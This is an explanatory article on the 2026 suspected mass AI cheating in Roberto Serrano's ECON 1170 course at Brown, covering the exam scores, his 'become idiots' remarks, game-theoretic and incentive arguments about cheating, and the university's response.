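# Roberto Serrano's "become idiots" remarks and the debate over AI cheating at Brown

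## The course, the two exams and the scores

Roberto Serrano is an economist at Brown University, a private Ivy League university in Providence, Rhode Island. In the spring of 2026 he let the students in one of his courses take their midterm exam at home, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He suspected that many of them had used an AI chatbot, so he moved the final exam into a classroom, where the average was about 48. The case became widely known at the end of June, when the Spanish newspaper El País published *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026). A day later Fortune published *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026), whose title comes from Serrano's remark about people who let AI do their work for them.

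People have since argued over whether the scores prove cheating and what universities should do about AI. Nearly everyone starts from the same few numbers, but press reports of them sometimes differ.

### Serrano and ECON 1170

Serrano, a 61-year-old from Madrid, has taught at Brown for 34 years. He went blind at 17, when a retinal disease he had had since early childhood took the rest of his sight within months. He learned Braille, studied economics at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid and earned a doctorate at Harvard. In the Washington Post article *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, Svrluga (2026) describes how Serrano's father helped him reconstruct his scrawled lecture notes so that he could copy them out in Braille. In his own classes, an assistant now writes on the whiteboard and runs the slides, while Serrano prepares the exercises and does the tutoring himself.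 He told Pascual that he treats his blindness as one more constraint in an optimization problem.

Serrano studies game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. He is known for applying it to markets. He is an editor at Games and Economic Behavior, the field's leading journal, and has written two widely used textbooks.

Serrano has taught ECON 1170, Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, for nearly two decades. It is an advanced undergraduate course in mathematical economics. Welfare economics is the study of when one way of sharing out goods is better for a society than another. Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a single collective decision, as a voting rule does. Work in both subjects consists largely of stating assumptions and then either proving that a conclusion follows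 from them or finding a counterexample.

A standard textbook example, not taken from Serrano's exam, illustrates the work. Three voters rank three options. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle and produces no winner. This cannot happen if the options lie along a line, say from low to high taxes, and each voter has a favorite point and likes options less and less as they move away from it in either direction. One option then beats or ties every other. A student has to be able to show why the statement "with three voters, majority voting never goes round in a circle" is false in general but true under these conditions.

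Serrano's midterm was of this general kind. According to Pascual, Serrano changed some assumptions in models the class had already seen and asked students to show whether certain statements were true or false under the new assumptions. A student who had only memorized the lecture proofs would have had trouble with it.

The course is hard. Before the spring of 2026, Serrano had never had more than 30 students in it, and in some years he had only eight. That spring, 86 signed up. He attributes the increase to the take-home format of both the midterm and the final, which the syllabus stated from the outset.

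### Why the exams were take-home

On December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students at Brown and wounded nine. He opened fire in a classroom during a review session for the introductory economics course taught by Serrano's colleague Rachel Friedberg. One of the students killed, Ella Cook, had come to Serrano's office that week to introduce herself. She planned to take his intermediate microeconomics course and had asked him to be her adviser. Two of the wounded were in one of his classes, and both survived after weeks in danger.

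The next semester began little more than a month later. Serrano told Pascual that he had been in a bad state for some time himself, and that many students still felt anxious on campus. He thought classroom exams would put unnecessary strain on them, so he decided to let them take their exams at home for the first time in his 34 years at Brown. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026), a short article based on a later interview, says that the university recommended remote exams after the shooting. In the earlier interviews, Serrano describes the decision as his own, and Whitford (2026), in *Brown Professor Suspects Most of His Class Used AI to Cheat*, an article for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, quotes him saying "it was appropriate".

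Serrano chose a take-home, closed-book exam, which students take outside class with nobody watching, though they may not use notes, books or any other help. Ivy League universities have some tradition of such exams. Instructors have only the students' word that they followed the rules, and Svrluga reports that Serrano's students signed an academic integrity pledge when they took the test.

A take-home exam gives students practically unlimited time, so a professor can set harder problems and see how far they get. In a classroom, where students have perhaps an hour or two, a problem that takes much longer to solve would leave most of the class with a blank page. Serrano deliberately made the midterm harder than the ones he had set in earlier years. For that reason alone he would have expected lower marks for the same effort, though the extra time would have tended to raise them.

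### The midterm

The midterm took place on March 5. The 86 students who took it averaged 96, and 40 of them scored a perfect 100. The median was 98, according to *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams*, an article published in the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, while the course was still running. The 46 students without perfect scores averaged about 92.

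In earlier years the average on the midterm had ranged from 65 to 80. That is the range in both Whitford's and Gioino's articles; Serrano had earlier told The Brown Daily Herald 65 to 85, and the difference matters little, since 96 is well above either ceiling. (The Korea Daily gives a single typical figure of around 65, which is the bottom of the range in the other accounts.)

Pascual writes at one point that 89 students took the exam, but the same article puts enrollment at 86, which fits the later count of 59 students who sat the final and 27 who did not.

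Serrano's graders had meanwhile noticed odd passages in some of the answers, which resembled what ChatGPT produced when they gave it the same questions.

### The warning to the class

Serrano told the students, in class and in a written message, that he suspected many of them of cheating with AI and that the final would now be an in-person exam, a change his dean had approved. He did not throw out the midterm immediately, writing, "I am going to give the class a chance to prove me wrong."

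Serrano said that after the final he would compare how scores were spread on the two exams. If the distributions looked roughly alike, the midterm would count as planned. If not, he would void it and shift its share of the grade to the final, which was already worth 50 percent. He said he expected to void the midterm.

The rule applied to the class as a whole. If the other students' marks fell sharply, a student who had honestly earned a high midterm mark would lose it too, and could do nothing to prevent that. But no student would get a zero or a disciplinary charge merely because their own two scores were far apart.

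Serrano says the students were silent after his announcement. He told Gioino he thought most of those who had cheated were not in the room.

### Who left, and how the rest did

Twenty-seven of the 86 students never took the final. Gioino and Svrluga both write that all 27 "dropped" the course, but Whitford reports more precisely that 18 dropped it and nine stayed enrolled but did not show up for the exam.

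Of those 27 students, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. More than half of the 40 students with perfect scores were gone by the final, compared with five of the 46 who had scored lower.

The remaining 59 sat a three-hour exam in person. They averaged 48.6, which some reports give as 48. The average on the final had never fallen below 65. Nineteen students failed and three scored zero.

The two averages come from different groups, but the departure of strong scorers explains very little of the drop. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 59 students who stayed must have averaged at least 93 on the midterm, even if the five other students who left had each scored 99. Those 59 then averaged 48.6 on the second exam. The two exams differed in their questions and time limits as well as in their supervision.

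Some students did well on both exams. The highest mark on the final was 95, and Svrluga reports that the student who got it had also scored 95 on the midterm. Serrano told her that the course still had a very strong group with a good command of difficult material. That group was small if judged by how closely the two scores matched. Inside Higher Ed published a chart of both scores for the students who took the final, and Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* counts only two who came within 10 percent of their midterm result.

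The distributions plainly did not match, so Serrano voided the midterm, as he had said he would. In May he sent the data to the Brown committee that judges alleged cheating, according to Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog that quotes Whitford's article at length.

The Korea Daily reported in November that Serrano had later assigned the class an essay on the role of a university education and encouraged students to admit using AI tools, which they could do without risking a zero on the midterm because it no longer counted. Fifty-three of the 86 did so.

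## What Serrano said and the argument behind it

### The sentence and the headline

The remark about idiots comes late in Gioino's article, and Serrano was talking about workers when he made it. If workers "are just going to press a button" and have an AI agent do the job, he told her, "that's inscribing a world in which humanity has chosen to become idiots." He added, "We stop thinking." (An AI agent is a program that carries out a whole task on its own once someone has told it what to do. "Inscribing" is probably a slip or a mishearing for "describing".)

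Serrano describes what would follow if people gave up doing their work themselves, and he leaves open whether they have. Fortune's headline drops the "if" and keeps only the last six words of his sentence, so it reads as a verdict. Since the rest of the headline is about mass cheating at Brown, a reader could easily think Serrano was calling his own students idiots. His condition also includes the word "just", so it doesn't obviously cover someone who does more than press a button, such as by checking and correcting an agent's draft.

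Nine days after the Fortune article, Inside Higher Ed published a second version of the remark in Whitford's report. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* quotes this version and takes its title from it. Serrano said that society cannot let "a significant fraction of our best young minds think that cheating is okay". He said that this leads to "a failed society" and added, "We cannot choose to become idiots." Tom's Hardware prints an ellipsis before the last sentence, so he may have said something in between.

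"Cannot" here means "must not", since Serrano is appealing to people who still have the choice. His concern has also shifted somewhat. In the Fortune interview he worried that people would stop thinking because a machine does their work, and in the later one that talented young people would come to see cheating as normal. Either could happen without the other. If a company told its staff to use AI agents for everything, nobody would be cheating, but they might well stop thinking. A student who paid a friend to write an exam in 1990 was cheating without AI. Serrano treats the two as one problem because he believes they came together in his course, where the rules forbade outside help and the help he suspects students of using could do the whole exam.

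### The speech to the class

Serrano told Gioino that he had made a similar point to his students after grading the midterm. He told them that anyone who had pressed a button to have an AI agent do the exam was "showing to be completely irrelevant". He asked why they were at a university if they refused to learn, to work hard or to make the effort that critical thinking takes, and whether they thought they needed a Brown degree to press a button.

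He ended the class by pointing out that every one of them had signed the honor code. "Sadly, that's the value of your signature," he said.

Serrano addressed the remark to the whole class, though he guessed that most of the cheaters had stayed away that day. If he was right, most of the students who heard the rebuke had kept their word and didn't deserve it.

Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026) excerpts Whitford, who wrote that Serrano "heard crickets" in response. The silence isn't strong evidence either way, because guilty students had reason to keep quiet, as did honest students who didn't want to draw suspicion or speak for their classmates.

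The accounts disagree about when Serrano asked "why are you here?" Gioino places the question after the midterm, while Svrluga places it after the final, when Serrano told the class he was voiding the midterm. He may have asked it twice. After the midterm, students could still have taken it as a challenge and learned the material in time for the final, but after the final it could only be a reproach.

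### Effort and irrelevance

Serrano makes several claims, and a person could accept some and reject others. The most basic is that learning takes effort, which he draws partly from his own life. He told Svrluga that losing his sight at 17 gave him the clear idea that "learning and succeeding doesn't come without effort". He also tells students that their grades won't matter years from now. The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (2026) quotes him as saying that what will matter is "how much they learned and how much stayed in their ..."

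This is hard to dispute for a course built on proofs. Serrano already knows whether the statements on his exam are true, so he doesn't need 86 more proofs of them. Students benefit from working out the proofs themselves, so a chatbot's proof gives them very little, however good it is.

Work outside a university is different because an employer usually does want the answer. If an agent can produce a correct report in a minute, the employer loses nothing when the employee doesn't struggle through writing it. To extend his argument from students to workers, and so reach the "idiots" sentence, Serrano must also assume that people who stop doing the work lose the ability to think, and that this is a serious loss even when the work still gets done. Experiments could test the first assumption. The second is a judgment about what makes a good life or a good society, and in the interviews he states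 it without arguing for it at any length.

His claim about irrelevance is about being useful to others. A student who adds nothing to what the chatbot returns can be replaced by anyone with the same chatbot. This assumes that a student who has learned the material would add something. In a small example from the midterm, Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that ChatGPT answered one question with a "very convoluted contradiction argument" where a short, direct proof would do. A proof by contradiction assumes that the statement is false and shows that something impossible follows. A student who understood the question could have found the shorter proof.

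But the example depends on the chatbot being clumsy, and a better one might find the short proof immediately. Laurent Lessard, an engineering professor at Northeastern University who served on a task force on AI and assessment, told Svrluga that AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours. A Slashdot commenter went further than Serrano would, arguing that if education can't make a person smarter than an AI prompt, "it is functionally worthless". On that view, students who study are as irrelevant as those who had AI do the work, and Serrano's warning fails as career advice.

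Serrano could answer in two ways. He could say that somebody has to decide what to ask for and judge whether the result is good, and that people who have never solved such problems themselves will do this badly. He could also point to his own remark, "We stop thinking", which he treats as a loss in itself. The second answer would hold even if the first, which is a prediction about jobs, turned out to be wrong.

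### The value of a Brown degree

Serrano draws most on economics when he replies to students who say they are at an elite university for the credential and don't much care what they learn. He was responding to a New York Times essay by Theo Baker, who was about to graduate from Stanford. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Baker had called cheating "omnipresent" there, and according to Pascual, Baker wrote that he didn't know one person who had never used AI to get through a college assignment.

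Serrano rejected the argument that a student who wants only a job has no reason to learn if a famous name on the diploma is enough to get hired. He called it a "very naive analysis". "The Brown label is Brown for a while," he told Gioino, but if the university keeps graduating mediocre students who haven't learned, "the market is going to find out" eventually.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a graduate who learned the material is worth 100 to an employer and one who didn't is worth 40. When hiring, the employer sees only that both have a Brown degree, so it offers everyone the average. If 90 percent of graduates learned the material, the average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. If only half did, it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70.

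| Share of graduates who are skilled | Average worth, and so everyone's pay | Skilled graduate's pay compared with worth | Unskilled graduate's pay compared with worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94 | 6 less | 54 more |
| 70% | 82 | 18 less | 42 more |
| 50% | 70 | 30 less | 30 more |
| 30% | 58 | 42 less | 18 more |

The honest graduates bear the loss. Their skills are unchanged, but what their classmates did cuts their pay from 94 to 70. The unskilled graduates' pay also falls by 24, which is Serrano's point against the credential-seekers, who were counting on a label worth 94. But at 70, the unskilled graduates still earn 30 more than their work is worth.

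"For a while" also matters. Until employers notice the change, they keep paying 94 for graduates worth 70 on average. By then, the students who cheated first may have been hired, and later classes, including people who never cheated, will find that the degree has lost value.

The example rests on several assumptions, the most obvious being that employers have no other test of skill, when many do. One Slashdot commenter described interviewing a candidate with a degree from the University of California, Berkeley, and a glowing résumé. The interviewers turned the candidate away because they agreed that the person couldn't break down and solve hard problems. An anonymous anecdote proves little, but interviews and work samples are common, and where they work well the skilled graduate gets 100 and the unskilled one 40, whatever the average is. They also become more attractive as the label weakens.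 In the example, a skilled graduate would gain only 6 by proving their ability when the average is 94, but 30 when it is 70. So honest graduates lose at most roughly what it costs them to prove their skill some other way.

Grades can help provide such proof by distinguishing between people with the same degree, but they are less useful if AI raises them. Greenfield (2026), in *Student AI use is fuelling grade inflation*, reports on a paper in which Berkeley researcher Igor Chirikov adds students' use of AI for essays and code to the usual explanations for rising grades. On Serrano's midterm, 40 of 86 students had a perfect score, so an employer could hardly have used the marks to identify the best student.

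The argument also assumes that much of students' value to employers comes from what they learn at Brown. Some employers may care mainly that Brown admitted the person, and cheating after admission doesn't change that. AI might also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled graduates at work. If an unskilled graduate with a good AI system is worth 80 instead of 40, the average falls from 98 to 90 as the skilled share drops from 90 to 50 percent, a loss of 8 instead of 24. The claim about irrelevance is uncertain for the same reason. Serrano's economic case is strongest if people who understand the work remain much more useful than people who can only ask AI to do it.

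Finally, even a student who accepts all of this has little reason to stop cheating. In a graduating class of 1,000, one more unskilled graduate lowers the average by 60 ÷ 1,000, or 0.06. The cheater saves weeks of work and loses 0.06 in pay, while the other 999 lose 0.06 each. Economists call this a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if nobody cheated, but each student gains by cheating. Brown therefore has a much stronger reason to protect the degree than any individual student does. Besides warning students, Serrano, a game theorist, told Gioino that universities need guardrails and must "be prepared to implement consequences" if those fail.

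### Credibility, and the uses of AI he accepts

In his interview with Pascual, Serrano also argued that universities shouldn't hide such cases. If academics no longer defend truth, decency and honesty, he asked, "what kind of credibility are we going to have as academics?" He was unhappy with how Brown's leaders had answered him.

A professor who submits a passing grade vouches that the student has learned the subject to some standard. If the professor believes a machine did the work, they are saying something they think is false, which would be wrong even if no employer or anyone else ever found out. It would also weaken their other public statements that rely on their reputation for being careful about the truth.

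The principle was harder to apply. According to Aftermath's *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart* (2026), Serrano made the final worth 80 percent of the grade and passed everyone who scored at least 40 on it, although his usual cutoff was 50. He had some reason to be lenient, since the students had signed up expecting a take-home final, but some of them passed an advanced course that spring with marks that would have failed them in another year.

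He doesn't want universities to reject AI altogether. "I'm sure there are appropriate uses of AI," he told Gioino, and he thinks it could be very useful to students and help them learn. He weighed this against the risk to academic integrity, which he called "a value we cannot drop". He didn't say which uses he had in mind, but his distinction between pressing a button and making an effort suggests an answer in easy cases. A student who asks a chatbot to re-explain a proof from a lecture still has to understand the proof, while one who pastes in an exam question doesn't have to understand the answer. The distinction is less helpful for cases in between, such as when a student asks for a hint on the hardest step of a proof and writes the rest without help.

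### How the story spread

Serrano's account became public in stages, and the "idiots" remark came fairly late. The Brown Daily Herald reported the story in April as one of several complaints from Brown economists about suspiciously good homework and take-home exams. Serrano discussed the exam and called the distribution of midterm scores "absolutely ridiculous." By April 28, the UCLA Faculty Association's blog series *Straws in the Wind* (2026) had reposted part of the article, but the story spread little further that spring.

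El País changed that on June 28. By then Serrano had the results of the final, and Pascual presented the case as the biggest known cheating scandal in the Ivy League, with conclusive evidence against at least 50 students. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the opening paragraphs in *AI cheating on math econ at Brown*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on the case in its public database of AI incidents, *AI-Driven Cheating Scandal Uncovered at Brown University* (2026), with the same date as the El País article. The entry's AI-generated summary states as fact that at least 50 students used ChatGPT to cheat, though nobody had yet ruled on any student's case. The Providence news site GoLocalProv was more careful and used "alleges" in its headline, *“Massive Cheating” in Brown University Class, Alleges Professor*.

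Fortune published Gioino's interview, which included the "become idiots" remark, on the evening of June 29. The Chronicle of Higher Education, a trade newspaper for universities, published its own report on July 6.

Inside Higher Ed published Whitford's article on July 8, and many people learned of the story from its chart of students' scores on both exams. FlowingData, a data visualization site, credits the chart to Whitford. Most students' two scores were far apart. One student fell from 100 to 16.5. Another, who became a minor hero online as "student 22", rose from 55 to 59.

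People who shared the chart quickly began counting cheaters. Samantha Hancox-Li wrote on Bluesky that morning that the entire class had cheated, "with the exception of maybe two people". The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, in a post that Why Evolution Is True reproduces, congratulated three students and added that 27 others had already left, "so the reality is even worse". A commenter on Slashdot, which picked up the story on July 10, put the number at about 85 out of 89. Aftermath was more cautious and noted that a few other students had plausibly earned both their marks honestly. The higher counts are well above Serrano's figure of at least 50. People reached them by treating nearly every large drop as proof of cheating, although the final was a different exam with a three-hour limit.

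By mid-July, much of the attention had moved from the students to the university. On July 13 a radio station's website carried Fox News' *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass AI cheating* (2026), and the Washington Post article followed the same week. Serrano told Svrluga that hundreds of people at all kinds of schools had contacted him after the El País interview, and that most confirmed his belief that worry about AI in the classroom is widespread. People who share his worry are more likely to contact him, so their messages are weak evidence of how common it is.

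## The view that incentives and exam design are to blame

Serrano thinks his students should have kept their word, but some people who responded to his remarks think he shouldn't have relied on it. They think much of the fault lies with whoever designed the exam, because students did what people tend to do when something forbidden is valuable, easy and hard to detect.

### Krueger's letter

Joachim Krueger, a psychologist at Brown, argued this in April, before the story had spread far beyond the university. In a one-paragraph letter to the student newspaper, *Response to ‘After AI cheating concerns’*, Krueger (2026) predicted that students will use AI and hope that nobody notices, or that their professors will excuse them because college is stressful. He cited John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, for the view that selfishness is a law of nature and that we shouldn't judge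 it morally. He wrote that universities need "systems that protect students from themselves and their cheating classmates". He enjoyed the irony of students making "suckers" of game theorists. He added that if economists think they can create a course in which nobody cheats, they should do it "without appealing to morality and conscience", or leave the matter to psychologists.

Krueger doesn't develop the argument, but the facts of the case give it considerable support. With nobody watching, students could cheat at little risk, and those who obeyed the rules may have given up marks. Serrano attributes the unusually large enrollment to the take-home format. Some students may have signed up because they dreaded sitting in a classroom after the shooting. But an unsupervised exam in a hard course is especially attractive to someone who plans to cheat, and Serrano, as an economist, might have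 foreseen this.

Brown's own rules also give professors some responsibility for preventing cheating. The *Academic Code* (2022) urges faculty to avoid procedures that make it easy to cut corners or get unauthorized help. In July, a university committee quoted the passage in its *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). Serrano now partly agrees. He told Gioino that take-home exams make it "too easy for students to succumb to temptation", and from now on homework will not count toward grades in his courses.

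The most persuasive part of Krueger's letter is the phrase about cheating classmates. A professor who trusts everyone can leave honest students worse off than if he trusted nobody, even though he may see his trust as a kindness to them.

### Two students on a curve

A small game shows why. Two equally able students take an unsupervised exam, and their professor grades on a curve, meaning by rank. Suppose, for illustration, that the top grade is worth 30 and the lower grade 0. If both students are honest, or both cheat, each has an even chance of the top grade, worth 15 on average. If only one cheats, the cheater is certain to get the top grade. An honest student also learns something, which is worth 5 after subtracting the effort.

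| One student's payoff | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 15 + 5 = 20 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Cheats | 30 | 15 |

Cheating raises a student's payoff from 20 to 30 if the other student is honest, and from 5 to 15 if the other student cheats, so each student does better by cheating whatever the other does. But if both cheat, each gets 15 instead of the 20 they would have had if both were honest. They have the same chance of the top grade as before, and neither has learned anything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

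Laurent Lessard, the Northeastern engineering professor, described the same pressure to Svrluga. Students know they will compete for jobs and places with classmates who use AI, so they could have a powerful incentive to use it too. A columnist for Inside Higher Ed calls much cheating "opportunistic and/or defensive" and imagines a student, Billie, who has reason to think most of her classmates are cheating. She can cheat too or accept one of the worst grades in the class.

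Irene Zheng, who studies applied mathematics and economics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that in many economics classes there, only 30 or 40 percent of students get an A, and that the extra pressure "creates a mindset where students are more likely to cheat."

There is no published report that ECON 1170 was graded on a curve. A curve would have severely hurt honest students. At Zheng's higher figure, 34 of the 86 students could have received an A, but 40 had perfect scores on the midterm. The student who scored 95 on both exams came first on the final but ranked behind all 40 of them on the midterm.

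Suppose that without a curve, honest work earns a grade worth 15 and cheating earns one worth 30, whatever other students do. An honest student then gets 20, counting what they learned, and a cheater gets 30. A student still gets 10 more by cheating, but an honest student no longer loses when a classmate cheats, and two cheaters each do better than two honest students. The cheating harms people outside the game, such as employers who trust the grades and graduates who hold the same degree.

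Serrano's usual passing mark of 50 suggests that he graded at least partly against a fixed standard. If he did, his students were still tempted to cheat, but they had less reason to say they had to do it to keep up.

### The chance of being caught

So far, nobody in the game gets caught. If cheaters can be punished, cheating pays only when

gain > chance of being caught × penalty.

The penalty here is everything a student loses by being caught, including the grade. If cheating gains a student 10, as in the table, and the penalty is 50, the chance of being caught has to reach 20 percent before cheating stops being worthwhile, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. Doubling the penalty to 100 halves the required chance to 10 percent. But harsh penalties do little when students don't expect to be caught. If they think the chance is 1 percent, the penalty would have to be 1,000, which is more than 30 times the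 value of the top grade.

AI makes both sides of the inequality worse. A student who wanted someone else to do a proof-based exam once had to find a person who could do it, pay them and trust them to keep quiet. Suppose those obstacles reduced the gain from cheating from 10 to 2, so that a 4 percent chance of being caught was enough to cancel it. A chatbot is nearly free and there is no accomplice who might talk, so the gain is now the full 10. If the actual chance of being caught is 5 percent, a student who would have stayed honest before will cheat now, despite being no less moral.

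Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, makes a similar point in an essay on the case. Cheating used to take time, effort, subtlety and "a sort of bravery", and universities could cope with the occasional student who managed it. Chatbots remove those requirements for everyone at once. One reader of the essay thought it statistically unlikely that so many students had suddenly lost their morals, and asked instead how the system had failed.

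Students at Brown had some reason to think the risk was low. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025), published the autumn before the exam, Jonathan Pober said the committee that judges cheating cases had no standardized method for dealing with AI. Pober is a physicist and a former member of the committee.

The economist David Friedman writes in *AI and Exams* that a university wants grades to give employers accurate information, while many students want that information to flatter them. Tests also show students what they haven't understood and show professors what to teach again. Nobody gains by cheating on a test that doesn't count toward the grade, so Friedman thinks tests that are hard to police, like Serrano's midterm, are fine as long as they don't count. For tests that do count, he thinks the professor should either watch the students or make serious efforts to catch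 and punish cheaters. He suggests that Serrano could have asked students with suspiciously good midterms to explain some of their answers and failed those who obviously couldn't.

Readers of the post found problems with both suggestions. One pointed out that showing an answer is correct is easier than coming up with it, so a student could study a chatbot's proof afterward and pass the interview. Another, a university professor, wrote that many students won't learn the material at all without a high-stakes test. If a grade doesn't count, students gain nothing by cheating, but they also lose one of the main reasons to study.

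### What students say

No student from ECON 1170 seems to have spoken publicly about the midterm. The closest thing to a student account is the 53 admissions of AI use in the essays Serrano assigned later, but press reports give only their number. Several other Brown students have given general reasons why people cheat.

Liam Fitzgerald, who studies business economics, told The Brown Daily Herald that many people who cheat have "a lot that's going on in their life" and don't believe they can learn the material in the time they have. Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics at Brown, similarly said that students in formal cheating cases usually haven't studied and are "panicking like crazy". Love Wallace, the dean who reviews the allegations, said cheating is generally "a split second decision" made under immense pressure.

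That could describe some of Serrano's students, who took the midterm less than three months after the shooting. But they had practically unlimited time. That should have eased the panic of students who were only slow or nervous, though not of those who had hardly studied. Copying answers to a whole exam also takes longer than a split second, so a student has time to stop.

Genie Dickens, who studies biology and economics, blamed the practice exams that professors hand out, because students then know what will be on the test. She said some write formulas on a note or store them in a calculator. This complaint about exam design hardly fits the midterm, because memorized proofs weren't much use on it and students working at home had no need to hide notes.

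Another possible excuse is that students don't know the rules. Nick Burleson, a computer engineering student, told The Brown Daily Herald that some of his professors allowed a little AI and others none, and that "nobody has a clue of what to do." The Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026) also reports that more than half of about 3,000 Brown syllabi from 2023 to 2025 had no policy on generative AI. This is a real problem for homework but a poor excuse on a closed-book exam, because a student who may not open the textbook can hardly think that a chatbot is allowed. Friedman's readers argued about this too. One thought any take-home exam was an invitation to use books, the internet and friends. Another replied that "closed book" unquestionably rules out AI, just as it rules out search engines.

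People who explain their own cheating have an obvious reason to blame their circumstances. This matters less for Fitzgerald, Dickens and Zheng, who were speaking about students in general, than for the answers to an exam set by Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *To Stop Cheating in School, Address the Root Cause*, Grant (2026) recounts that some students warned him the day before a take-home exam that classmates planned to cheat with AI. He replaced his usual questions with an essay on how to motivate students to stop cheating. Hardly any of the 95 students described cheating as a violation of integrity, and a majority made excuses, such as stress or everyone else doing it.

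Grant was shocked, but his question may have encouraged such answers. He had asked students to apply what they had learned about organizational psychology, and a good answer would probably discuss pressure and what other people do. A student could write such an essay and still think cheating is wrong.

### Myers, Coyne and the question of blame

The biologist PZ Myers thinks the students mostly don't deserve blame. In *No! You're saying students cheat?* (2026), a post on his blog Pharyngula, he recalls that his students' scores "shot up" when the pandemic forced him to give exams online. He knew why, but he didn't punish anyone because he "couldn't blame them for taking advantage of the system." He later moved his exams back into the classroom. He still gives weekly online quizzes, worth less than 10 percent of the grade, and tells students to "cheat freely" on them and work together, since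 they teach one another that way.

Myers also called Serrano's conditional promise to count the midterm a "phony deal", because Serrano should have known that the scores would fall. But Serrano had told the class that he expected them to fall, so the offer wasn't dishonest.

Another biologist, Jerry Coyne, replied on his blog Why Evolution Is True that not blaming the students amounts to telling them "It's okay to cheat if you can get away with it." This is a little unfair to Myers, who clearly wanted the cheating to end, since he stopped giving online exams as soon as he could. But Coyne is right that Myers moves too quickly from "I could have predicted this" to "I can't blame them", because we still blame people who steal from an unlocked shop even though we can predict that some will.

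The quizzes aren't a good comparison either. Students who work together when Myers tells them to aren't breaking a rule or deceiving anyone, whereas Serrano's students had signed a pledge not to get help.

A professor who sets a careless exam and the students who cheat on it can both be at fault. Brown's academic code contains a request that faculty not make cheating easy, followed by a reminder to students that dishonesty "dilutes the value" of everyone's grades. The Christensen Institute's *AI and academic cheating* examines the root causes of cheating but states that "the goal here isn't to excuse cheating".

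Von Neumann's views don't fit Krueger's argument well. The remark about selfishness probably comes from *John von Neumann (1903–1957)*, a 1958 memoir by von Neumann's friend, the physicist Eugene Wigner. Wigner writes that von Neumann thought it as foolish to complain that people are selfish and treacherous as to complain about the laws of magnetism. But he adds in the next sentence that intellectual dishonesty in science, and taking credit for other people's results, did make von Neumann indignant. Handing in a chatbot's proof as one's own isn't scientific fraud, but it is much closer to what angered von Neumann than ordinary selfishness is.

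Alberto accepts much of the incentive argument but still blames the students. Alberto calls the case a "tragedy of the commons", in which each student can gain by abusing the professor's trust until no student gets trusted again. Alberto thinks most of Serrano's students "are already idiots", because they were clever enough to cheat but "too dumb to glimpse the collective dilemma staring at them."

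Idiocy seems to be the wrong accusation. A student who understands the payoff table still gains 10 by cheating, and losing take-home exams mostly hurts later students. If the cheaters deserve blame, it is because they broke a promise in a way that harms other people, and a very intelligent person can do that.

### The students who stayed honest

Some of the 86 students almost certainly didn't cheat. The student who scored 95 twice is one likely example. Another is "student 22", since anyone copying from a chatbot that could do the midterm would have scored far higher than 55. Both had the same opportunity to cheat as their classmates. If grades and the risk of punishment were all that mattered, and the risk was as low as it seems to have been, they would have cheated too.

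The obvious explanation is that cheating makes some people feel guilty. We can add this to the condition, so that cheating pays only when

gain > chance of being caught × penalty + guilt.

If cheating brings a gain of 10, with a 5 percent chance of being caught and a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 2.5, so the net gain is 7.5. A student will cheat unless their guilt would outweigh that net gain. Since people differ in how guilty they would feel, some students may cheat while others taking the same exam stay honest.

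Guilt may also depend on what other people do. Suppose there is no chance of being caught, and a student's guilt from cheating is 12 when most classmates are honest but only 4 when most of them cheat. The gain of 10 then outweighs the guilt only when most classmates cheat. Either honesty or cheating can therefore sustain itself among the same students taking the same exam. This would explain why "everyone else is doing it" is a common excuse, and why a professor might care a great deal about what students believe about one another.

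So Krueger is probably wrong to rule out appeals to conscience, since conscience seems to have kept some students honest when nobody was watching. Grant, at the other extreme, argues in a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Cheating Death* that people with strong moral identities see cheating as a violation of their own values, and that the best way to build such an identity is to have students regularly think about the ethical consequences of their actions from a young age. That may be true, but the process is slow, and professors meet students only after many of their habits have formed. Fortune (2026) published an essay in June arguing that many students have already encountered cheating by the time they reach college and think it sometimes makes sense, partly because of the pressure to succeed.

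Serrano did appeal to students' conscience with the pledge. Judging by the later admissions, signing it wasn't enough to deter most of the class from cheating when a perfect score took almost no effort. It might have been enough if they'd had less to gain or had thought they could be caught. A professor can change what students gain by cheating and how likely they think they are to be caught much faster than he can change their character.

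## Brown University's response and the case for less punishment

Serrano reported his class to Brown and thinks the university did far too little. Brown responds that he never gave it what it needed to act.

### Two accounts

Serrano told Gioino that he sent his evidence to the dean of the college and to the provost, Brown's chief academic officer, and that neither answered at first. He then took the case to the Standing Committee on the Academic Code, an elected, faculty-led body that judges alleged cheating, and received a note calling the incident "a wake-up call". He said the provost never answered. According to Pascual's article for El País, it was the president who met him with absolute silence, so Serrano may have written to both the provost and the president.

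Whitford, quoted in Why Evolution Is True, writes that Serrano sent the committee his data in May and heard nothing back. This seems to contradict the account of the note, but Pascual's wording suggests that the note came from the dean, so the committee may well not have replied. After Serrano went public in late June, the committee asked him, through his department chair, to file a separate complaint against each student he suspected and attach copies of their exams.

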